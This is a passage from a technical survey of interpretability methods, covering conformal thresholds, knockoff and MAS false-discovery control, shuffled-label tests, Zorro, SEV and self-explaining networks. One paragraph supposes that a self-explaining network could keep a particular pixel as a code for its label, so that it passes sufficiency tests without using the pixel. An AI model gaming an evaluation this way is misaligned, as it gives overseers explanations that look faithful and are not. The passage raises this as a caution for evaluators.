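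Alkhatib and Lowry threshold features by their signed scores. In an additive model with two classes, once the kept features recover the model's label, keeping more of them in score order never loses it, so the proof would hold. Their networks aren't additive, and most have more than two classes. Dogs and Cats has only two, yet its pixel cuts reached an agreement of 0.887, so the number of classes can't fully explain the result.

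Agreement can fall much further than this in principle. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when keeping more can increase the error, the ordinary conformal rule can have an expected error arbitrarily close to the maximum. A small invented case comes close. Suppose every input has three features:

- A strong feature, with a score spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, gives the right answer alone.
- A misleading feature, with a score 0.01 lower, reverses the answer when added.
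- A weak feature, with a score of 0.1, restores it.

With 19 calibration inputs and an allowed error rate of 10%, the threshold will be around 0.55. For nearly every new input, this threshold keeps the strong and misleading features and drops the weak one. The label stays the same only when the threshold falls between the two higher scores, which happens about 2% of the time, although the method's guarantee is 90%.

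It is unknown how much of the measured shortfall comes from this gap. Alkhatib and Lowry don't count how often a recovered label is lost again at lower thresholds, and a difference between the calibration and test images could have a similar effect. The better results for regions are consistent with the explanation but don't confirm it, since adding a whole region may disturb a network less than adding scattered pixels.

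### Repairing the guarantee

The repair is to record a different value for each calibration input, the highest threshold at which the label holds *and* at which it also holds for every lower threshold:

$$s_i = \max\{\, t : \hat y(x_{i,S_u}) = \hat y(x_i) \ \text{ for all } u \le t \,\}$$

Such a value always exists, because a low enough threshold keeps every feature and so preserves the label. If the label stays the same at every threshold, even one that removes all the features, we can use the input's largest score.

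The rest of the method stays the same. Let $r$ be $\epsilon(k+1)$ rounded down, and let the shared threshold $\hat t$ be the $r$-th smallest of the values $s_1, \dots, s_k$. The proof has two steps:

1. If $\hat t \le s_{\text{new}}$, the label holds at $\hat t$, because it holds at every threshold up to $s_{\text{new}}$. A label flip therefore requires $s_{\text{new}} < \hat t$.
2. If $s_{\text{new}} < \hat t$, the new value is among the $r$ lowest of all $k+1$ values. Every position is equally likely, so the probability is at most $r/(k+1)$, which is at most $\epsilon$.

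This is a special case of a general result by Angelopoulos and colleagues, which covers any bounded loss. They replace the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one, then apply the ordinary conformal rule. When the loss is a label flip, lower thresholds are more cautious, and the rule gives the same $\hat t$.

The repaired rule produces longer explanations. In the six-feature example, the recorded value falls from 2.0 to 0.6, and the kept set grows from one feature to five. In the invented case with a misleading feature, the rule keeps every feature. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that this approach works well only when the loss already falls almost steadily as the settings become more cautious.

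On real photographs, a guarantee can require keeping nearly every pixel. Alkhatib and Lowry also tried a version that adds pixels until their scores reach a calibrated total. With FastSHAP on Flowers 102, it kept 99% of each image's pixels, and the label still changed for 4.4% of the images. A repaired percentile cut would have to keep more than 99% of the pixels to guarantee 99% agreement in this setting.

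The repair also needs more computation during calibration. A search for $\sigma_i$ can start from the shortest explanation and stop at the first one that works, while a search for $s_i$ starts from the full input and continues until the label first flips, because every kept set that the final threshold could produce has to pass the test. Calibration can limit the work by choosing 100 candidate thresholds in advance, using them for every input, and picking the final threshold from among them. Each calibration input then takes at most 100 model runs.

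### Weaker guarantees and other losses

A less conservative approach uses the average flip rate across inputs instead of tracking each input separately. Suppose there are 100 calibration inputs and ten candidate thresholds, and a different pair of inputs loses its label at each threshold. The average flip rate is 2% at every threshold. But the repaired rule counts an input as lost at every threshold from its first flip upward, so its rate rises from 2% at the lowest threshold to 20% at the highest.

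The alternative requires only that the average flip rate meet the target at the chosen threshold and at all lower ones. Here it would accept even the highest threshold for a 5% target. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares the two approaches and shows that the average-based curve is never higher than the other. However, the average-based rule has no correction for a small calibration set, and Angelopoulos and colleagues claim only that its guarantee holds asymptotically, as the number of calibration inputs grows.

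The protocol from the previous section, which picks the sparsest candidate that meets a target on the calibration set, also has a guarantee. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) bounds how far the expected error of such a rule can exceed its target when the candidates include one that is always safe, such as keeping every feature. The bound depends on the number of calibration inputs and the number of candidates.

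For 2,924 inputs and 100 candidates, the bound allows an excess of about 4.5 percentage points. For the earlier example with 500 inputs and five candidates, plus the option of keeping everything, it allows about 8.9 points, so a target of 10% label flips guarantees only a rate of at most 18.9%. The bound covers the worst case, and actual results will often be much closer to the target.

Conformal rules can also limit changes too small to flip the label. Let $L_i(t)$ be the largest absolute change in the predicted class's probability at threshold $t$ or any lower one. The rule takes the highest threshold that satisfies

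$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} L_i(t) + 1}{k + 1} \le \alpha$$

The expected change on a new input is then at most $\alpha$. With 199 calibration inputs and a limit of 0.05, the changes can total at most 9, an average of about 0.045. This would detect cuts that keep the label but badly overstate the model's confidence, if they are common enough to affect the average.

### Knockoffs and false selections

Conformal calibration does not limit how many unnecessary features an explanation keeps. Other methods, from statistics, control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of irrelevant features among those selected. A feature is irrelevant here if it adds no information about the outcome once the other features are known. These methods assess features across a whole dataset instead of explaining one prediction.

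The best-known method uses *knockoffs*, which are fake copies of the features. It works as follows:

1. Make a fake copy of every feature without looking at the outcome. The copies must be so realistic that swapping any feature with its copy leaves the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged.
2. Fit one model to the real features and the copies together, and measure the importance of each.
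3. For each feature $j$, subtract the copy's importance from the real feature's: $W_j = |Z_j| - |\tilde Z_j|$.

A relevant feature should score higher than its copy, which makes $W_j$ positive. An irrelevant feature and its copy are statistically interchangeable. Swapping them would only reverse the sign of $W_j$, so $W_j$ is as likely to be $+0.2$ as $-0.2$.

This symmetry makes the negative values useful. The number of features at or below $-t$ is an estimate of how many irrelevant features are at or above $t$. The method selects all features with $W_j \ge t$, using the smallest $t$ that satisfies

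$$\frac{1 + |\{j : W_j \le -t\}|}{|\{j : W_j \ge t\}|} \le q$$

where $q$ is the highest acceptable false discovery rate. With $q = 0.10$, some invented counts might look like this:

| $t$ | At or below $-t$ | At or above $t$ | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 | 38 | 2/38 = 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 3 | 50 | 4/50 = 0.08 |
| 0.15 | 5 | 60 | (1 + 5)/60 = 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 70 | 10/70 = 0.14 |

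The method chooses $t = 0.15$ and selects 60 features, of which about six may be irrelevant. The extra 1 in the numerator makes the guarantee valid for any number of features. It also means that with $q = 0.10$ the method selects either at least ten features or none.

Ordinary relevance scores can also be positive or negative, but they can't replace $W_j$ in this formula because a negative relevance score indicates that the model used the feature. In the six-feature example with $t = 0.5$, four features score at least 0.5 and two score -0.5 or less. The formula gives (1 + 2)/4, or 0.75, which would mean that three of the four supporting features were false, although all four contributed to the output.

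The formula can also underestimate the false share. Some versions of LRP never produce negative scores, so the numerator is always 1 and the estimate is small for any long explanation, even one full of noise. The formula works only if the scores of irrelevant features are scattered evenly around zero, but Shapley values and integrated gradients give exactly zero to features the model ignores.

### Testing patterns inside a language model

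Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to patterns that a sparse autoencoder had found inside Pythia-70M, a small language model. He tested the 512 patterns, out of 32,768, with the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. He fitted a logistic regression to these patterns and their fake copies to predict whether each review was positive or negative.

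At a target of $q = 0.1$, the threshold on $W_j$ was 0.158, and 129 patterns passed. The formula implies that at most 11 patterns had a value of -0.158 or lower.

The guarantee depends on realistic copies, and Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian distribution with matching correlations. Activations in a sparse autoencoder are mostly zero, and one of his ten highest-ranked patterns was active in only 5.2% of the sentences. A Gaussian copy of such a pattern is almost never zero, so a model could distinguish the two even if the pattern were irrelevant. The actual false discovery rate may therefore differ from 10%.

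Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the tested patterns carry no information about the sentiment, but an informative pattern can also fail the test if its signal is too weak to detect in the sample. He also describes patterns with strongly negative values as misleading, but irrelevant patterns are expected to produce some negative values by chance, and the threshold rule relies on this.

The logistic regression predicts the reviews' correct labels, so passing the test shows that a pattern is associated with sentiment, but not that Pythia uses it. Enkhbayar notes that stronger claims would require intervening on the model.

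### Avoiding the fake copies

Realistic copies of the features are hard to make when the features' distribution is unknown. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures* (Wen, Ren and Zou, 2026) proposes a method, MAS, that doesn't need such copies. MAS replaces a feature with a constant, which acts as a baseline value, and measures how much worse a fitted model then predicts the outcome.

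The symmetry comes from splitting the data. MAS measures the model's error with the real feature on one half of the held-out examples and with the constant on the other half. If the feature is irrelevant, the difference is only random variation between the two halves, so it is about as likely to be negative as positive. The researchers draw a new split for each feature, because otherwise the irrelevant features would all get nearly the same value and pass or fail together.

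The threshold rule resembles the one for knockoffs but leaves out the extra 1, and its guarantee is only asymptotic. Wen and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated data with 300 features, 10% of them relevant, and a target false discovery rate of 20%:

| Examples | MAS, false discoveries | MAS, relevant features found | Knockoffs, false discoveries | Knockoffs, relevant features found |
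|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 19.6% | 47.9% | 0.7% | 18.2% |
| 500 | 19.5% | 65.4% | 4.9% | 61.4% |
| 700 | 19.8% | 85.1% | 14.8% | 93.0% |
| 1,000 | 19.4% | 95.6% | 18.1% | 98.6% |

MAS found more of the relevant features in small samples, and knockoffs found more in large ones. In another simulation, the features had more extreme values than a Gaussian distribution would produce. When those features were also strongly correlated, the false discovery rate rose to 29.5% for knockoffs but stayed at 20.4% for MAS with its best model. The knockoff copies were Gaussian, so this is some evidence that the problem with Enkhbayar's copies could matter in practice.

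MAS is also sensitive to the choice of constant. Wen and colleagues recommend a value 1.64 standard deviations above the feature's mean. With 400 examples, raising it to 2.33 standard deviations increased the share of relevant features found from 47.9% to 78.5%, but the false discovery rate reached 21.9%, slightly over the target. The method also needs a good predictive model, because a model that has missed a relevant feature will predict no worse without it.

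### Networks trained on shuffled labels

Another way to decide whether a relevance score is high is to compare it with the scores that arise when the data contain no real signal. Yelmen, Alver and colleagues (2024) did this in *Interpreting artificial neural networks to detect genome-wide association signals for complex traits*, using neural networks that predict schizophrenia from 290,522 positions in the genome. Their data came from 1,814 patients and 7,325 other people in the Estonian Biobank.

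They trained ten networks, scored every position with integrated gradients, and averaged the absolute scores over the patients. At first they used percentile cutoffs. The 99.99th percentile selected 30 positions and the 99.95th selected 145, and they call the choice between such cutoffs "essentially arbitrary".

Yelmen and colleagues trained ten more networks on shuffled disease labels to get a less arbitrary standard. Any relevance in these networks comes from noise. They fitted a curve to the noise scores and drew many simulated scores from it. The p-value of a real position is the share of simulated scores higher than its own.

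The looser percentile cut yielded seven regions of the genome. The strongest had a p-value of about $5 \times 10^{-8}$ or less. The other six had p-values between $3.4 \times 10^{-6}$ and $3.5 \times 10^{-5}$, which would not pass the strict limit of $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$ (0.05 divided by the number of positions). Earlier studies had linked the strongest region to bipolar disorder, a genetically related condition, but two conventional analyses of the same data found no significant positions.

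Shuffling the labels avoids the need for fake features, and Yelmen and colleagues rejected knockoffs partly because the copies would have made their network much larger. But they compare every position with the same pool of noise scores, so a position that tends to score low even on noise could have a real effect and still not stand out. The fitted curve matched the scores only from integrated gradients, so they couldn't get reliable p-values for the other two attribution methods they tried.

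### Three questions about a feature

Conformal calibration checks whether the kept set of features preserves the model's prediction, while knockoffs, MAS and shuffled labels test whether a feature is related to the outcome in the world. Neither kind of method directly shows whether the model uses a particular feature.

Suppose a credit model relies on income and, because of an accident in its training data, also gives a little weight to the last digit of the applicant's phone number. It has no access to past defaults. For one applicant with a high income, the answers might be:

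| Feature | Needed to preserve this prediction | Used by the model | Related to repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | yes | yes | yes |
| Last digit of phone number | no | yes | no |
| Past defaults | no | no | yes |

A knockoff test on repayment data would correctly exclude the phone digit, but anyone checking the model for faults needs to know that the model uses it. A conformal explanation could also omit the digit, because the label is the same without it.

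The direct way to find out whether a model uses a feature is to change only that feature and run the model again. A single change in the output proves that the model uses it, but if the output stays the same, the feature may still matter for other values or other inputs.

A knockoff test can also check which features the model uses if the model's outputs replace the real outcomes. It then tests whether the output still varies with a feature when the other features are fixed, and its threshold limits the share of selected features that the model doesn't use. The test works poorly when features are nearly duplicates, such as income and a detailed job title. A realistic copy of either one is almost identical to the original, so even a feature the model relies on may not score higher than its copy.

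## Choosing the features directly instead of cutting scores

Every threshold described so far, with or without a statistical guarantee, cuts a ranked list, so it can only keep the top-scoring features. The smallest set of features that preserves the prediction may be different.

Suppose we add a third feature to the AND model. Features x1 and x2 add 4 to the output when both are on and nothing otherwise, x3 adds 3, and the model answers "yes" when its output is above 3.5. With all three on, the output is 7 and the Shapley values are 2, 2 and 3. Because x3 scores highest and x1 and x2 tie, a threshold can keep either all three features or only x3, which changes the answer to "no". But x1 and x2 are enough for a "yes". A search finds that pair by running the model on sets of features in order of size, which takes at most seven runs.

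The computation needed grows quickly with the number of features. Even counting only pairs, a 10,000-pixel image has about 50 million sets of pixels. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, prove that finding the smallest sufficient set for a neural network is NP-complete even when a fixed baseline replaces the missing features. No known algorithm for such a problem avoids exponential work in the worst case. Approximating the smallest size is also hard, so practical methods find a small set that may not be the smallest.

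### Zorro's greedy search

A greedy search adds one feature at a time, always choosing the one that helps most. In the three-feature example, a greedy search for the highest output starts with x3. It then gets stuck, because adding x1 or x2 alone doesn't change the output.

Zorro, the method that Funke and colleagues developed for graphs, measures progress differently. It gives everything outside the set $S$ random values $z$ and estimates how often the model keeps its label:

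$$\text{agreement}(S) = P_z\big[\hat y(x_S, z) = \hat y(x)\big]$$

If each feature outside the set is on half the time, the example looks like this:

| Features held on | Output with the others off | Agreement with the others random |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 25% |
| x3 | 3 | 25% |
| x1 | 0 | 50% |
| x1, x3 | 3 | 50% |
| x1, x2 | 4 | 100% |

A greedy search for agreement adds x1, then x2, and stops at the right pair. Holding x1 on raises agreement right away because x2 is sometimes on by chance. The search works less well for larger combinations. In an AND of twenty features, agreement starts at about one in a million, so an estimate from 100 random inputs would rarely show any progress until the search had fixed about fifteen features.

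On Cora, the citation network, Zorro explains a paper's label by choosing from 1,433 words and the papers near it in the network. The explanation contains the chosen words in the chosen papers. The search has three steps:

1. Measure the agreement for each word with all the papers visible, and for each paper with all the words visible. Start with the best of these.
2. Test the ten highest-ranked remaining words and the ten highest-ranked remaining papers, and add whichever gives the highest agreement.
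3. Repeat step 2 until agreement reaches a target, such as 0.85 or 0.98.

Each estimate takes 100 runs of the model. An average neighbourhood in Cora has about 41 papers, so the first step takes roughly 147,000 runs and each later step up to 2,000. On a much smaller artificial graph, an explanation took 7 seconds for the lower target and 15 for the higher one, compared with 0.01 seconds for gradients.

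Funke and colleagues compared Zorro with soft masks that they had converted to hard masks by the rules described earlier. The table gives results for one model on Cora, with the reported entropies converted into typical numbers of words:

| Explanation | Words kept | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer, top 30% | 430 | 0.72 |
| GNNExplainer, top 50% | 716 | 0.86 |
| GNNExplainer, above 0.01 | nearly all 1,433 | 0.98 |
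| Gradients, top 30% | 430 | 0.80 |
| Gradients, top 50% | 716 | 0.89 |
| Gradients, above 0.01 | 98 | 0.89 |
| Zorro, target 0.85 | 7 | 0.87 |
| Zorro, target 0.98 | 15 | 0.97 |

All three conversions kept far more words than Zorro. But none cut the soft masks to 15 words, so we don't know how well the top 15 words by gradient would have done. Agreement is also the quantity that Zorro maximises. In a more independent test, a network retrained on only the ten words Zorro chose most often reached an accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.79 when trained on all 1,433 words.

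Cutting scores worked much better when the cut kept the right number of nodes. On the artificial graph, where the correct explanation was a house of five nodes, Funke and colleagues had the other explainers keep exactly five, which again used knowledge of the answer. Gradients multiplied by the input had a precision of 0.89, so on average about 4.5 of the five nodes were correct. Zorro's precision was 0.95 for the lower target and 0.90 for the higher one, but it typically returned only two or three nodes. The comparison dates from 2021, so it doesn't cover newer explainers.

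Zorro measures agreement over random versions of one input, whereas a conformal threshold limits label flips across new inputs. Zorro's search stops as soon as an estimate passes the target, so it favours sets whose estimates are too high by chance. On Cora, explanations that had passed the 0.98 target scored 0.97 when measured again, or 0.88 when the search had used only 10 runs per estimate.

The target also applies only to the kind of replacement used in the search. On a denser network of Amazon products, explanations for one model reached 0.98 with random replacements, but only 47% of the labels stayed the same when zeros replaced everything outside the explanation. Explanations for another model were long, typically needing about 305 of the 767 words and 119 products.

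A search can also find more than one explanation for the same prediction. For about half of the 300 nodes tested in each citation network, a version of Zorro found between two and ten explanations that didn't overlap. A reader who sees only one of them could wrongly conclude that the model needed those particular words.

### Training a network to explain itself

Zorro has to search again for every input, whereas Bassan and colleagues do most of the computation during training. Their network outputs a prediction, along with a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. The method still cuts scores, because it keeps every feature whose number reaches a threshold $\tau$.

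During training, the network processes each input twice, first in full and then with other values in place of the dropped features. Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises differences between the network's prediction from the kept set and its prediction from the full input. The third is the sum of the feature numbers, which discourages the network from keeping every feature. The weights $\lambda$ and $\xi$ set the balance between accuracy, faithfulness and length.

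Once trained, the network took about 0.00001 seconds to produce an explanation on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.8 seconds for Anchors and 195 seconds for SIS, which are both search methods. But training took 3,159 seconds instead of 477.

Bassan and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different values of $\tau$. Faithfulness in this table is the share of test images that kept their label when random values replaced the dropped pixels:

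| $\tau$ | Faithfulness | Pixels kept | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.88% | 3.96% | +0.39 |
| 0.5 | 87.54% | 9.08% | -0.09 |
| 0.7 | 96.44% | 11.80% | -1.79 |
| 0.8 | 86.97% | 12.63% | -2.08 |
| 0.9 | 86.43% | 6.65% | -1.24 |

Raising the threshold on a fixed set of scores can only shorten the explanation. Here it gets longer between 0.5 and 0.8 because each row comes from a separately trained network, which learns different numbers for its threshold. With one result per threshold, we can't tell how much of the variation comes from the threshold and how much from chance differences in training.

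The replacement values had a much larger effect. On MNIST, one network learned to preserve its label against the worst changes an attack could make to the dropped pixels, with each change limited to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. It kept 1.42% of the pixels, or about 11 out of 784, and the label held for 99.28% of the images. When black replaced the dropped pixels, the label held for only 11.82%, close to chance for ten digits. The 11 pixels had seemed sufficient because the network still received a slightly altered version of the whole digit. A network trained with black replacements kept 23.69% of the pixels, and its label held for 96.52% of the images.

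Explanations from a model trained this way describe the new model, so they can't account for the old model's decisions. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 4.7 percentage points, so at least some predictions changed.

The retraining also complicates the comparison with Anchors and SIS, which explained ordinary networks. The self-explaining networks were trained on inputs with altered features, so their higher faithfulness on several datasets may come partly from handling such inputs better.

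A self-explaining network can also learn to predict from features it wouldn't otherwise rely on. When Bassan and colleagues reduced the penalty on explanation length almost to zero on MNIST, the networks kept about half the pixels. The researchers attribute this to the arbitrary starting values of the explanation output, and think an arbitrary half of the image was probably enough for the prediction.

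In principle, the network could use the kept set as a code. It might keep one particular corner pixel whenever it recognised a cat, then output "cat" whenever its input contained only that pixel. The explanation would pass every test of sufficiency, even though the network had not used the pixel to recognise the cat.

### Fixing the number of features

Zorro fixes a target level of agreement and lets the explanation's length vary. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) instead limit the length in their method for probabilistic linear explanations. The user sets a maximum of $k$ features, and the method searches for the explanation with the lowest error within that limit.

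The method describes each input as a list of yes-or-no conditions, coded as +1 and -1. An explanation gives each condition a weight, with at most $k$ weights other than zero, and the weighted sum must equal the model's prediction:

$$w \cdot x = f(x)$$

In their example, a model offers an applicant a loan at 8% interest. With a budget of two features, the explanation is that a low debt ratio lowers the rate by 3 percentage points and a short credit history raises it by 11.

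The same weights also give a value for every other applicant. The explanation claims that anyone whose weighted sum is also 8% should get a rate of about 8%. *Relevance error* measures how far the model departs from this claim, using outputs scaled to between -1 and 1:

$$\text{relevance error} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac14 \big(f(z) - f(x)\big)^2 \;\Big|\; w\cdot z = w \cdot x\Big]$$

For a model with two classes, this is the share of matching inputs that get a different label.

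*Fidelity error* averages the explanation's mistakes over all the sampled inputs, including those that don't match:

$$\text{fidelity error} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac14 \big(w \cdot z - f(z)\big)^2\Big]$$

This average can be misleading when an explanation matches few applicants. Suppose it matches only 5% of the sampled applicants, with an average error of 0.5 on those and no error on the rest. Its fidelity error is 0.025, which looks excellent, but its relevance error is 0.5. The applicant who receives the explanation always matches it.

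Koriche and colleagues prove a limit on how much the average can hide. They sample inputs by flipping each of the applicant's conditions independently, with odds of $e^{-\sigma}$ to 1, so a larger $\sigma$ keeps the samples closer to the applicant. The chance that all $k$ conditions in the explanation stay the same is at least $1/(1+e^{-\sigma})^k$. Every such input matches, so the matching cases make up at least that share of the average. Therefore

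$$\text{relevance error} \le (1 + e^{-\sigma})^k \times \text{fidelity error}$$

The multiplier grows with the budget:

| Budget $k$ | $\sigma = 0$ | $\sigma = 2$ | $\sigma = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.29 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.89 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.56 | 1.20 |

A larger budget can't raise the lowest achievable error of either kind, because every shorter explanation remains available, but it can loosen the bound. Going from two features to five improves the bound only if fidelity error falls to less than about two thirds of its previous value at $\sigma = 2$, or less than an eighth at $\sigma = 0$. The bound is informative mainly for short explanations or for samples close to the original input.

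The researchers minimise fidelity error because it is much easier to estimate using every sample than using only the matching ones. One of their algorithms finds the exact best weights for the samples. The faster one repeatedly adjusts the weights, cuts them back to $k$, and restores the match with the prediction. Like thresholding, it makes cuts, but it can correct the remaining weights afterwards.

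In their experiments, LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error than their algorithms, which they attribute to LIME not having to match the prediction it explains. Both of their algorithms consistently had a lower relevance error than LIME across the budgets, spreads and numbers of samples they tested. They designed the method to reduce this error, but it is also the one that matters to the person receiving the explanation.

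### Sparse Explanation Value

An exhaustive search is often feasible for tables with few columns. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV) as the smallest number of features that must change to flip a prediction. It compares the person being classified with a reference, such as the population average, for which the model gives the opposite prediction.

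SEV has two versions. SEV+ starts from the reference values and counts how many must be replaced with the person's values to produce the person's prediction, which is a form of sufficiency. SEV- starts from the person's values and counts how many must be replaced with reference values to reverse that prediction, which is closer to comprehensiveness.

In their loan example, a model labels an applicant high-risk. The applicant rents, wants more than $10,000 and finished high school, while the reference has a mortgage, a smaller loan and a bachelor's degree. Giving the reference the larger loan is enough to make it high-risk, so SEV+ is 1. But reducing the applicant's loan isn't enough to make them low-risk unless their housing or education changes too, so SEV- is 2. An explanation that named only the loan amount would give a sufficient reason for the label but poor advice on how to change it.

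The search tries all single changes, then all pairs, and so on up to a limit. With 20 features and a limit of five changes, that takes at most 21,700 runs of the model. Sun and colleagues report that SEVs are usually so low that the search takes milliseconds. A restricted version leaves out features that an applicant can't change, such as age. Sun and colleagues also train models to have lower SEVs. This makes the explanations shorter, but they explain a different model, as with self-explaining networks.

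### Do short explanations fit inside longer ones?

Lowering the threshold on a ranked list adds features to the explanation and removes none, so the shorter explanation is always part of the longer one. This property is called nesting. Separate searches for each length don't guarantee it. In the three-feature example, the single feature that gives the highest output is x3, but the best pair is x1 and x2, so a reader who asked for a second feature would no longer see x3.

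| Method | What the user sets | Do the sets nest? |
|---|---|---|
| Cut on relevance scores | Threshold | Yes |
| Zorro | Agreement target | Yes, within one search |
| Self-explaining network | Threshold and length penalty, before training | Not necessarily between networks |
| Probabilistic linear explanation | Number of features | Not necessarily |
| SEV | Reference | Not necessarily between SEV+ and SEV- |

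Zorro's sets nest because its search never removes anything. One search for a target of 0.98 also produces the explanations for every lower target, with almost no extra computation. But a poor early choice stays in every longer explanation.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns a ranking that works well at many lengths, though it ranks the internal components of language models, such as attention heads, instead of input features. Each training step keeps a random number of components, replaces the others with their values from a different input, and adjusts the scores to preserve the model's original behaviour. Because the number keeps changing, the same ranking has to work for both short and long lists.

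Arora and colleagues compared this with two methods that learn a separate mask for each level of sparsity and use about 50 times as much compute. The single ranking did significantly better than both on a public benchmark, even though its sets have to nest. However, they note that the benchmark's main score gives most of its weight to large sets. They also learn one ranking for a whole task, so the result may not carry over to explanations of single predictions.

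Nesting matters most when someone sees the same prediction explained at more than one length. A doctor might see three findings behind a diagnosis and ask for two more. If one of the original three then disappeared, the doctor could reasonably wonder whether it had mattered. A lender that gave two reasons in a notice and four on appeal would have a similar problem if the four didn't include the original two. Someone who sees only one explanation loses nothing when the sets don't nest, and may get a shorter explanation.
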